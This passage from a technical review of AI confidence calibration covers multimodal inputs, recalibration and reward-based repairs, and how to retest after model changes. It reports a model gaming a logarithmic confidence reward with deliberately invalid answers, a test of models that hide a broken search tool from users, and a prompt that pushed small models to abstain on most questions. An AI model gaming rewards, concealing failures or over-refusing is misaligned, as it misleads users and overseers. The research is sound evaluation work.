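The new picture can't contain more information about the original scene than the description did, but LLaVA used it better. If the calibration errors were all overconfidence, LLaVA's average confidence was between 97% and 99% each time, so differences in ECE came mainly from differences in accuracy. LLaVA's developers had fine-tuned it to answer questions about pictures, and it was best calibrated on that kind of input. Most models have probably been trained on more formulas and tables like IsoBench's than on plots and drawings of the same problems.

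### Video and screens

Xuan and colleagues tested models on video with VideoMMMU, a set of questions about educational videos. The models received 32 still frames from each video. Some questions test perception of what the video shows, others test comprehension, and the hardest require the model to apply the lesson to a new problem.

| Model | Measure | Perception | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
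| o3 | Accuracy | 74.6% | 71.2% | 41.7% |
| o3 | ECE | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.092 |
| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | 74.9% | 62.3% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | ECE | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.549 |

The two models were about as accurate as each other on both perception and application questions, but only o3 adjusted its confidence. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, so o3's average confidence must have fallen by at least 16 points from perception to application. If GPT-4.1's calibration errors were overconfidence, its average confidence was about 97% on perception and 96% on application. These tests have no matching text version, so they can't separate the difficulty of video from the difficulty of the questions.

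None of these experiments tested an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. The vision-only version of MMMU-Pro is the closest, because a screenshot also presents text as part of an image. Such an agent would probably have this problem as well as the overconfidence agents show on long tasks.

### Sound

Models that take audio input also build on text models. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-Omni predicts its own success on audio questions. They compared its P(IK), the forecast it makes before answering, with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. The 7-billion-parameter version had an ECE between 0.054 and 0.114 on four benchmarks covering speech, music and other sounds.

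On MMSU, a benchmark of spoken language, that version had an ECE of 0.212 on perception questions and 0.041 on reasoning questions. Kuan and colleagues infer that the model overestimates how well it perceives speech but judges its reasoning well. The 3-billion-parameter version was better calibrated on perception (0.093) than on reasoning (0.170), so the inference may not hold beyond one model. Its ECE on the whole benchmark was 0.044, lower than on either part. This can happen when overconfidence on one kind of question cancels underconfidence on another. Both versions did worst at predicting whether they could recognize emotions on SAKURA, another of the four benchmarks.

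A well-calibrated model should become much less confident when the recording is removed. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, removed the audio from multiple-choice questions and tested four open models. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points. The entropy of ten sampled answers rose from about 0.54 to 0.67, which is still roughly half the entropy of random guesses among four options. The AUROC of the models' token confidence fell from 0.740 to 0.632, so their mistakes also became harder to detect. Removing the question but keeping the audio and the options lowered AUROC by only 0.010. Grace and Wang didn't measure ECE, but the large drop in accuracy and small rise in uncertainty resemble the results with pictures.

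Grace and Wang also found that a model can appear unwilling to abstain because of how a test is laid out. AQUA-Bench includes questions that the recording can't answer, and it lists the option to decline last, as option E. When Kuan and colleagues tested Audio Flamingo 3 on it, the model got only 18% right. Grace and Wang moved the correct answer through every position, and the model scored 19.7% when the answer was option E and 54.5% when it was one of the others. Much of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be a bias against option E.

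Background noise causes confident mistakes in speech recognition too. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. In heavy noise, 10% to 20% of its tokens were wrong despite confidence above 70%.

These studies tested finished audio models without comparing them with the text models underneath. They can't show whether adding sound changed calibration on text.

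### Several kinds of input at once

When a model accepts text, images and sound together, the inputs may contradict each other. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave ten models matching text, images and audio, then corrupted some of the inputs. The models relied mostly on the text, stayed highly confident and usually abstained less often than the remaining evidence warranted. The benchmark measured confidence differently for different models, so its figures can't be used to rank them.

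*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) found that most standard confidence measures got sharply worse at detecting mistakes when an open-ended answer drew on several non-text inputs. *OmniHalluc-L* (2026) notes that closed models don't expose their token probabilities, which leaves outsiders with fewer measures to choose from.

A spoken equivalent of IsoBench would compare calibration on the same questions asked aloud and in writing. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) includes a very small version of this comparison with Qwen2.5-Omni. On one question, the right answer got a probability of 0.90 in writing and 0.22 in speech. On another, the probabilities were 0.35 in writing and 0.90 in speech, and on two more they were nearly equal. Four questions are too few to measure calibration, and these were chosen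 because the model had earlier answered them correctly in writing and wrongly in speech.

A model trained on text, images and sound from the start has no earlier text-only version to compare it with. Directly testing how the images and sound affected its calibration on text would require a second model, trained the same way but on text alone.

*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) offers some evidence that mixing inputs need not harm calibration. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to estimate how probable a statement is, given text, audio or video. Training on a mixture improved performance on each kind of input, and the model had a lower calibration error than models of up to 32 billion parameters that hadn't had this training. But the training directly targeted accurate probabilities, unlike ordinary vision or audio training, and the test covered only ten topics.

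## Can lost calibration be restored, and does the repair last?

Developers can usually bring a model's confidence much closer to its accuracy, at least on questions like the ones they use for the repair. They have a harder time improving how well that confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Nobody knows whether these repairs last, because none of the studies behind them modified a repaired model again and then measured its calibration.

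### Adjusting confidence after training

Recalibration changes the reported confidence and leaves the model's weights alone. A developer collects questions with known answers, compares the model's confidence with its results, and fits a formula that converts the original confidence into a better one. Temperature scaling fits one number, T, and Platt scaling fits two, a and b. For a confidence p in a single answer, both can work on the log-odds, which are log(p ÷ (1 − p)):

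temperature scaling: new log-odds = log-odds ÷ T

Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × log-odds + b

Platt scaling's second parameter, a constant added to the log-odds, matters when a model is usually wrong. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a positive number T. Log-odds are zero at 50%, and this division can't change their sign, so it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If an agent always states 80% confidence but succeeds 30% of the time, even a very large T leaves its confidence just above 50%, about 20 points too high. Platt scaling can lower it to 30%.

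Neither method changes the order of a model's confidences (as long as a is positive), so AUROC stays the same. A recalibrated model can therefore have an excellent ECE and still be useless for spotting mistakes, as Mammen and colleagues found with DeepSeek-Coder. The order can change when a developer applies a temperature to the probabilities of several options. Suppose a model gives two options 50% each on one question, and on another gives one option 55% and three others 15% each. A temperature of 2 leaves the 50% unchanged but lowers the 55% to 39%, so the first question now has the higher confidence.

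### Why an old setting goes wrong

A fitted temperature corrects the mismatch between confidence and accuracy that existed when it was fitted. Suppose a model is right 81% of the time when it gives 95% confidence. A temperature of 2 lowers the 95% to 81%, matching the model's accuracy. If later fine-tuning lowers accuracy on those answers to 70%, the corrected figure is 11 points too high. If later training fixes the overconfidence, so that the model is right 95% of the time when it gives 95% confidence, the old correction makes it 14 points underconfident.

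Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, tested how well a setting chosen before fine-tuning works afterwards. They used a related technique called conformal prediction, in which the developer records the probability the model gives to the right answer on each of a set of held-out questions, then picks a cutoff that 90% of those probabilities exceed. For a new question, the system returns every option above the cutoff. The returned set should contain the right answer about 90% of the time, and the actual share of questions on which it does is called the coverage.

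The researchers fine-tuned five models on one task after another and kept using the original cutoffs. In the most extreme case, coverage for Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. A single round of training on SST-2, a sentiment task, cut Pythia-1.4B's coverage on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, from 87% to 34%.

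The model began at 30% accuracy on MNLI, a task with three possible answers, so it was already guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The change of only two points that Shihab and colleagues stress is therefore weaker evidence than the Llama result that confidence can go wrong while accuracy stays nearly the same. Old cutoffs also failed in the other direction, with coverage on some tasks later rising to 100%.

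Refitting solved most of the problem. On the hardest sequence of tasks, these were the losses in coverage for Llama-3 8B:

| Correction after fine-tuning | Coverage lost |
|---|---|
| None (original cutoffs) | 33.1 points |
| New temperature for each task | 11.4 points |
| One new cutoff shared by all tasks | 5.6 points |
| New cutoff for each task, from 200 examples | 1.8 points |

Ten training methods designed to preserve accuracy did much less for coverage, leaving losses of about 23 to 30 points.

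However, a system can restore coverage without restoring knowledge by returning more options. A set that lists all three MNLI answers always contains the correct one. Shihab and colleagues don't report how large the sets became. In their appendix, they also credit the new cutoffs with reducing the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.9, which is impossible because the method doesn't change the model's answers.

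### Training on questions with known answers

The other repairs change the model itself. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the cross-entropy loss that preference training had replaced. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, ECE on similar questions fell to between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 after temperature scaling. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. But the ranking of the two methods depends on the metric. Xiao and colleagues also measured class-wise ECE, which, like static calibration error, covers every option. On this measure, temperature scaling, the simpler method, did better for all four models, with 0.03 to 0.05 compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for fine-tuning.

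In a second version, the models also learned to predict the text of the questions. The Llama-based model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, and its ECE was 0.09. That gain is surprisingly large for training on 3,000 exam questions, and almost none of it appeared on a different set of questions. Some test questions may have had near copies in the training data.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to a "fundamental trade-off", arguing that a model can't be perfectly calibrated above some level of accuracy. Their definition of ECE doesn't support this. Any model that is right 83% of the time would have zero ECE if it gave 83% to its chosen option on every question and split the rest evenly, and its answers and accuracy would stay the same. The trade-off they observed must come from how they trained the models or the limits of what those models can learn.

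### Teaching a model to judge its documents

Retrieval needs a different repair because the miscalibration starts with unreliable passages. Liu and colleagues built training examples for their method, NOVA, from HotpotQA questions, each paired with three passages, some of which were false or irrelevant. The model being repaired wrote several responses to each question. In each response, it judged whether each passage answered the question and whether the passages agreed, then gave its answer and confidence.

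The researchers threw out responses that misjudged the passages or ignored their rules for handling bad passages. From the rest, they kept the response whose confidence was closest to the outcome, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. They then trained the model on the roughly 2,000 examples that remained.

Averaged over four question sets with artificial passages, ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and by about 0.1 for each of three other models. AUROC rose for all four, so their confidence scores also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, achieved between a third and two-thirds of the reduction in ECE. Training on the same answers and confidence figures, but without the judgments of the passages, did worse than that prompt for three of the four models.

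The repaired models still had average ECEs of 0.26 to 0.34, possibly in part because of how Liu and colleagues selected responses. A right answer at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01, so it scores better than a wrong answer at 20%, which has an error of 0.04. If a model gets a question right on only one of several attempts, that attempt and its high confidence are likely to become the training example.

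### Putting old weights back

Shi and colleagues had found that a fine-tuned model could still detect unanswerable questions but had stopped declining them. Their repair restores part of the model to its state before fine-tuning. It first estimates how much each neuron matters for declining such questions and how much it matters for the new task, using the squared gradient of the loss on 128 examples of each kind. It then ranks the neurons by

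priority = importance for honesty × log(importance for honesty ÷ importance for the task)

The method selects the top half of the neurons in each of the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed those neurons most, which comes to a fifth of the parameters. It resets them to their values from before fine-tuning and adds a small correction, because they no longer match the neurons around them. The procedure takes about four minutes on one GPU.

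After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a Llama model's refusal rate was on average 31 percentage points higher for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones across five tests. The repair raised this gap to 43 points and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only 0.35 points. But on FalseQA, the test of false premises that Shi and colleagues had used to diagnose the problem, the gap shrank from 23 to 18 points, even though the repaired model declined more questions.

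This repairs refusals, not calibration. It requires the original weights, which a developer normally has after fine-tuning an open model but not after fine-tuning a closed one through a company's service.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can repair stated confidence if the reward depends on it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer. If the model states confidence q and the penalty has weight w, the reward is

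right answer: 1 − w(1 − q)²

wrong answer: −wq²

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is then

p − w[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p − w·p(1 − p) − w(q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Stating the true chance of being right is therefore the best policy for any positive w. A model that does so can expect

p − w·p(1 − p)

The slope of this expression, 1 − w + 2wp, is the rate at which the expected reward rises as the model's answers improve. At w = 1 the expected reward is p² and the slope is 2p, so improving on hard questions adds little to the reward. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. At w = 1/3 the slope never falls below 2/3.

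A weight of 1 is also the largest at which a worse answer never has a higher expected reward. Above it, expected reward falls as p rises from zero, so when p is small the model does better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty creates the same incentive at any weight. With a weight of 1, an honest guess with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake at 0% earns zero. The honest guess has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

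*Beyond Binary Rewards* showed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it a perfect ECE and an accuracy of zero. With the Brier penalty at w = 1, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA.

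The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, with some of the passages needed to answer them removed to create real uncertainty. Training with the ordinary reward gave 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE was 0.03 and AUROC was 0.69. The higher AUROC means that the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, an improvement that temperature scaling could not have produced.

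That comparison is between two models trained from the same base, so it describes prevention more than repair. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also started from the model that had already trained with the ordinary reward. A Brier penalty alone made that model give empty answers at 0% confidence. Applying the penalty only to the part of the response that discussed and stated confidence avoided this. ECE fell to 0.08, so confidence matched accuracy better on average, but AUROC reached only 0.53, which means the model was barely better than before at recognizing its mistakes.

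### What a low error can hide

Xuan and colleagues applied such rewards to search agents, the kind of tool user that had grown more confident in its wrong answers in their pilot study. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, the results were:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence term | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| Brier penalty, w = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
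| Brier penalty, w = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

With w = 1, calibration looks excellent but accuracy falls by almost half. The derivation suggests that this happens because a model that already gives 0% confidence gets the same reward for a right answer (1 − 1 = 0) as for a wrong one (0), so the reward does not favor right answers. A small model that fails most questions early in training can get stuck in this state. With w = 1/3, a right answer at 0% confidence still gets a reward of 2/3.

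The larger Qwen2.5-7B fits this account. With w = 1, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 61.1% without the penalty to 65.2%, but on the harder SimpleQA Verified it fell from 40.7% to 24.4%. The guessing game shows, however, that low accuracy alone doesn't make the collapse inevitable.

The ECE and Brier score in the w = 1 row are identical, which is what would happen if the model stated only 0% or 100%. The squared difference between confidence and outcome is then always 0 or 1, and both metrics equal the share of answers on which the model's verdict was simply wrong. If the model also never gave 0% to a right answer, its AUROC would be

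1 − ½ × (0.091 ÷ 0.777) = 0.941

This matches the measured value exactly, and the same calculation reproduces the model's AUROC on the other two question sets. So the model almost certainly stated 100% on 31.4% of the questions and was right on 71% of those, and stated 0% on the rest and was wrong on all of them. It was overconfident by 29 points on the answers a user would act on. The ECE of 0.091 looks good only because most of the answers were wrong ones given with 0% confidence, which add no calibration error. The model also hadn't learned the policy that the reward favors, since it would have received a higher reward for stating 71% on the answers where it stated 100%.

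ECE and Brier score are also nearly equal in many of the other rows, including those for the margin-separated reward, so those models may have used mostly extreme confidence values too.

Xuan and colleagues designed the margin-separated reward to guarantee that any right answer earns more than any wrong one:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero gives the best confidence to state:

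q = β₁p ÷ (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

The confidence that the model does best by stating equals p, its chance of being right, only when β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67%, so the reward trains it to be overconfident. If β₂ is twice β₁, it does best by stating 33%.

With equal weights, the new reward is the Brier reward in another form. It equals (1 + β) times the earlier formula with w = β ÷ (1 + β), so β = 1/2 corresponds to w = 1/3. That reward already ranks every right answer above every wrong one, since the worst right answer scores 2/3 and the best wrong one scores 0. This may be why the last two rows of the table are so similar.

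The margin-separated reward raised AUROC for all three models on all three question sets, which is good evidence that these rewards do more than rescale confidence. Xuan and colleagues also report that their agents had lower ECEs than temperature scaling achieved, but this is weak evidence because they set the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it.

### New questions, live search and other tools

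Most of the repairs carried over to questions that weren't in the training data. The first and last rows below are averages over four models:

| Repair | Tested on | ECE without it | ECE with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Similar questions | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Brier reward, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
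| Margin-separated reward, Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| NOVA | Passages from a neural search of Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.30 |

ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is an easy test of transfer because it has the same multiple-choice format as the training questions. For two of the four models, the old temperatures carried over about as well as fine-tuning did. For Vicuna-7B, ECE was 0.022 with temperature scaling and 0.033 with fine-tuning.

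The six sets in the second comparison are more varied and include trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. An ECE of 0.21 is still far from good, but it is lower than the untrained base model's 0.40. Averages like these also include some lucky scores. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, the model trained with the ordinary reward looked well calibrated because it always stated 85% to 100% confidence and the questions were easy enough that it got about 90% right.

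Unusually, a repair worked better on new questions, those in SimpleQA Verified, than on familiar ones. Mistakes were already easier to detect on SimpleQA Verified before the repair, when the agent's AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.600 on Natural Questions.

Xuan and colleagues then replaced their fixed copy of Wikipedia with a live web search service. They report that the repaired agents were better calibrated than the ordinary ones, at about the same accuracy. AUROC was higher with the repair for Qwen2.5-3B (0.823 versus 0.659) but lower for Qwen3-4B (0.765 versus 0.825), so better discrimination didn't carry over to live search for every model.

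Nobody has tested whether a repair made with one tool works with another. Xuan and colleagues used the margin-separated reward for both search and code, but they trained a separate agent for each. The code agent's ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on the 2024 AIME. The reward helps with both tools, but a model trained to be calibrated when it uses search may still be miscalibrated when it runs code.

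### Changing a repaired model

The closest test of whether the repair lasts is a change of prompt. The HotpotQA model trained with the Brier reward normally wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* prompted it to skip the analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other sets. Most of the repair survived, but a developer who drops the analysis to save money would lose some of it.

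Further training is probably a greater threat to the repair. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on HotpotQA removed much of a Llama model's tendency to decline questions, and a learned tendency to state lower confidence could disappear in the same way. Later reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward could also undo it.

Gentler fine-tuning may reduce the loss of calibration. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) adapts the learning rate to the loss and compares stated confidence on TruthfulQA before and after fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points in one setting. The adaptive method caused a smaller increase and lost less accuracy on the new task than some alternatives did. However, the models hadn't been through a calibration repair first, and the Brier score also rises when a model gets more answers wrong.

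Recalibration is easier to renew than a repair inside the weights. A temperature or cutoff sits outside the model, so a developer can refit it after every change with a few hundred labeled examples. A repair inside the weights may also fade without the developer noticing. To find out how quickly that happens, researchers would need to fine-tune one of the repaired models on an ordinary task and remeasure its ECE and AUROC on the questions where the repair had worked.

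## How should a developer check calibration again after a change?

A developer should run the same questions through the old and new versions, ask for confidence in the same way both times, and compare the results question by question. A test of 100 questions will usually miss a 5-point change in overconfidence, while about 800 will usually catch it. The system cards (safety reports) that AI companies publish with new models mostly give error rates rather than calibration, and the main European and American rules don't explicitly require calibration.

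### Changes that call for a new test

Calibration can move whenever a developer changes what a model has learned, what it reads or how long it works. The experiments in earlier sections include an example of each:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Instruction tuning on OpenHermes multiplied Gemma2-2B's ECE on GlobalMMLU by six |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | One added line raised small models' mean abstention rate from 20% to 91% |
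| Retriever or document collection | A better search engine cut GPT-4.1's calibration error from 69 to 55 points but raised o3's from 13 to 17 |
| Tools | Prompting a 3-billion-parameter model to use Python probably widened its overconfidence gap on MATH-500 |
| Reasoning budget | With keyword search, higher effort tripled gpt-oss-120B's accuracy but raised its calibration error from 44 to 47 points |
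| Input type | GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.13 on problems written as text and 0.22 on pictures of them |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to overlook, because editing it feels like editing a document. Its effect also depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the rate of unintended harmful outcomes in tests of agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These figures don't measure calibration, but a prompt that made an old model suitably cautious could likewise have little effect on its successor, or make it too cautious.

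Some changes happen without the developer doing anything, such as when a search index gets new pages or a company updates a model but keeps its name. From August 6, 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one model in ChatGPT and an older one, released in July, in OpenAI's coding and office products. A developer who logs only the name can't tell which model produced an answer, so the log should also include the exact version, the date and a copy of whatever the tools returned.

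A developer should test calibration separately at each reasoning-effort setting that users can choose. More effort doesn't reliably improve even accuracy. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 changed the model's reported best setting on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high".

Picking a model's best setting after testing also inflates its score. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the highest score at any effort level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of five settings, and a developer tests each setting on a different set of 784 questions. The best of the five scores will be about 2 points too high on average, by luck alone. If the developer then takes confidence from a different setting, comparing it with that score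 shows very little about calibration.

### Running the comparison

The procedure is not complicated, but skipping a step can produce a convincing wrong answer.

1. Choose the questions before looking at either version's answers, and keep them out of training and recalibration.
2. Fix the prompt, the answer format, the sampling temperature, the grader and the method of reading confidence.
3. Run the old version twice, to see how much its results vary with no change at all.
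4. Run both versions with tools off and with tools on.
5. Run both again with tools that fail, return nothing or return misleading text.
6. Grade every answer without telling the grader which version wrote it.
7. Compute the differences question by question, then split them by task and by the quality of the evidence.

A test built from the old version's mistakes favors the new version. Suppose two versions are equally accurate, each right 80% of the time, and make unrelated mistakes. If the developer tests them on 500 questions that the old version got wrong, the old version scores 0% if it repeats its mistakes, while the new one scores 80%. OpenAI's hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra has a mild form of this problem because it uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI warns that the error rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. The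 comparison between models may also be biased if the older model was one of those whose mistakes users flagged.

The developer has to measure confidence the same way before and after the change, because Kim and Kang found that changing only the text before an answer can turn apparent underconfidence into overconfidence. If the new version uses a different chat template, the developer can't hold everything constant, and the best option is to test the new weights with both templates, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did.

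Tools need their own comparison for a similar reason. Here are some invented overconfidence gaps, in percentage points:

| | Tool off | Tool on |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 30 | 20 |
| New weights | 25 | 28 |

A developer who tests only without the tool sees a 5-point improvement and releases the new weights, but users, who have the tool, get a model that is 8 points more overconfident than before. Comparing the old model without the tool to the new model with it is no better, because it shows a 2-point improvement and hides both effects. The developer needs to test the old and new models, each with and without the tool.

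Live search adds another difficulty because the web may change between the two runs. With ordinary retrieval, the developer can save the documents for each question and give them to both versions. Agents write their own queries, so they need a fixed collection to search, like the one Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus. The developer can then run a smaller test on the live web.

### When the tool fails

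Testing calibration only with a working search tool doesn't show whether the model stays calibrated when the tool fails. The simplest way to test this is to keep the tool in the model's list of tools but make every call return an error. In other runs, the tool can return an empty page, passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer, or passages that support a false answer. If the model is well calibrated, its confidence falls by about as much as its accuracy in each case.

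OpenAI's "Broken Search Tool" test is close to the first of these. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but search is unavailable, and OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to admit that. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard developer prompt that its own products use to discourage this kind of deception. Users of those products should therefore see fewer failures, but a developer who builds on the model with a different prompt may not.

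A model could admit that a search failed and still be poorly calibrated, for example by stating 95% confidence in a guess. The same test could record stated confidence if one more line in the prompt asked for it.

### What to report

The developer should report accuracy, mean confidence, AUROC and confidence on wrong answers alongside ECE, because ECE alone can hide what matters to a user. The developer should measure confidence on wrong answers using only the questions that both versions missed, as Xuan and colleagues did in their pilot study.

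A developer should record refusals and missing confidence figures in their own columns. Filling a missing figure with 100%, as the BrowseComp-ZH grader did, counts a failure to follow the format as overconfidence. Refusals can shrink the calibration gap even if the model's confidence in the questions it answers hasn't changed. Suppose the old version answers 100 questions at an average confidence of 80% and gets 60 right, a gap of 20 points. The new version declines 30 of them and answers the other 70 at 80%, with 55 right, so its gap is about 1 point. But the old version might also have got 55 of those 70 right at 80% confidence. In that case, the new version has only learned to decline questions that the old one mostly got wrong. This helps users, but the gain would vanish if a later change made the model less willing to decline.

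A developer should also split the results by task, because overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another in the average. For a model with retrieval, the most useful split is by whether the documents contain the answer, lack it, contradict each other or support a false answer. An average over all four cases mostly reflects how often each occurs in the test.

Finally, a surprising change may come from the test rather than the model. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, 19 days after publishing them because the original runs had been misconfigured. When it later updated some of its alignment tests, it tested GPT-6 Astra on the new versions and published those results too. Retesting the earlier model is the right response to any change in the questions or grader, because a score from the old test can't serve as the baseline for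 the new one.

### How many questions are enough?

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero, because chance makes accuracy in each bin a little too high or too low and ECE adds up the gaps without regard to sign. In a bin with n answers and a true accuracy of p, the expected gap is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds n = 10 questions and √(p(1 − p)) averages about 0.40, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 0.03. Two perfectly calibrated models, each tested on its own 100 questions, would have ECEs that differ by about 0.03 on average.

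This noise floor depends on how widely a model's stated confidence varies. If the model states 90% every time and is right 90% of the time, all 100 answers share one bin and the expected ECE is only 0.02. A repair that trains the model to use the full range from 0% to 100% could therefore raise its measured ECE from 0.02 to 0.10, even though the model is perfectly calibrated before and after.

A developer can run a short simulation to estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance, given the same stated confidences. The simulation marks each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, computes ECE from these simulated grades, and repeats this a thousand times. If the measured ECE falls well inside the simulated range, the test has found no evidence of miscalibration.

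The overconfidence gap is better suited to a before-and-after test, because its errors have signs and average out. For each question, let

d = (new confidence − new outcome) − (old confidence − old outcome)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean of d is the change in the gap. If s is the standard deviation of d and δ is the smallest change worth detecting, the number of questions required is

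n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ. For s = 0.5 and a 5-point change, n = (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05)² = 784. With 100 questions, the smallest change the test can detect with the same power is 14 points.

The value of s depends mostly on how many grades flip. When confidence barely changes, d is close to zero for a question that both versions get right or both get wrong, and close to 1 or −1 for the rest. Its variance is then roughly the share of questions that flip:

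| Questions whose grade flips | s | Questions needed for a 5-point change | Detectable with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 314 | 9 points |
| 25% | 0.50 | 784 | 14 points |
| 40% | 0.63 | about 1,250 | 18 points |

A small edit to a prompt needs a smaller test than a new search engine does. Some grades flip even when nothing has changed, because the model samples its answers at random. Running the old version twice shows how many. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions.

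Using the same questions for both versions keeps these numbers manageable. If the developer used two separate sets and the model was right about half the time, each set would need 1,568 questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Answers to ten questions about the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than answers to ten questions about ten different documents.

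Other measures need more test questions. A developer can compare confidence on wrong answers only on questions that both versions get wrong. If the change in confidence on those questions has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a 5-point shift takes 126 of them. If both versions miss only one question in ten, the full test needs 1,260 questions, so a more accurate model needs a longer test. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10 with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and about ±0.15 with 90 right and 10 wrong.

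A developer who wants to catch a 5-point change on each task needs the 784 questions for every task. Checking ten tasks at once also gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tasks are independent. Lowering the false-alarm rate for each task from 5% to 0.5% fixes this but raises the requirement to about 1,330 questions per task. Few developers can run that many for every combination of task, tool and effort setting, so it makes sense to decide in advance which two or three combinations would do the most harm if they went wrong and use the questions on those.

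A small test that finds no significant change doesn't show that calibration survived. With 100 questions and s = 0.5, the 95% margin is about ±10 points, so even if the measured change is zero, the model could have become almost 10 points more overconfident. It is safer to set a tolerance before the test, such as 5 points, and release the new version only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below it. With 784 questions, the margin is ±3.5 points, and a version whose calibration hasn't changed would pass about 80% of the time.

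### What developers publish

OpenAI re-evaluated two of its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, when it put updated versions into ChatGPT four weeks after releasing the family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes tests of factual errors on conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to measure the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets.

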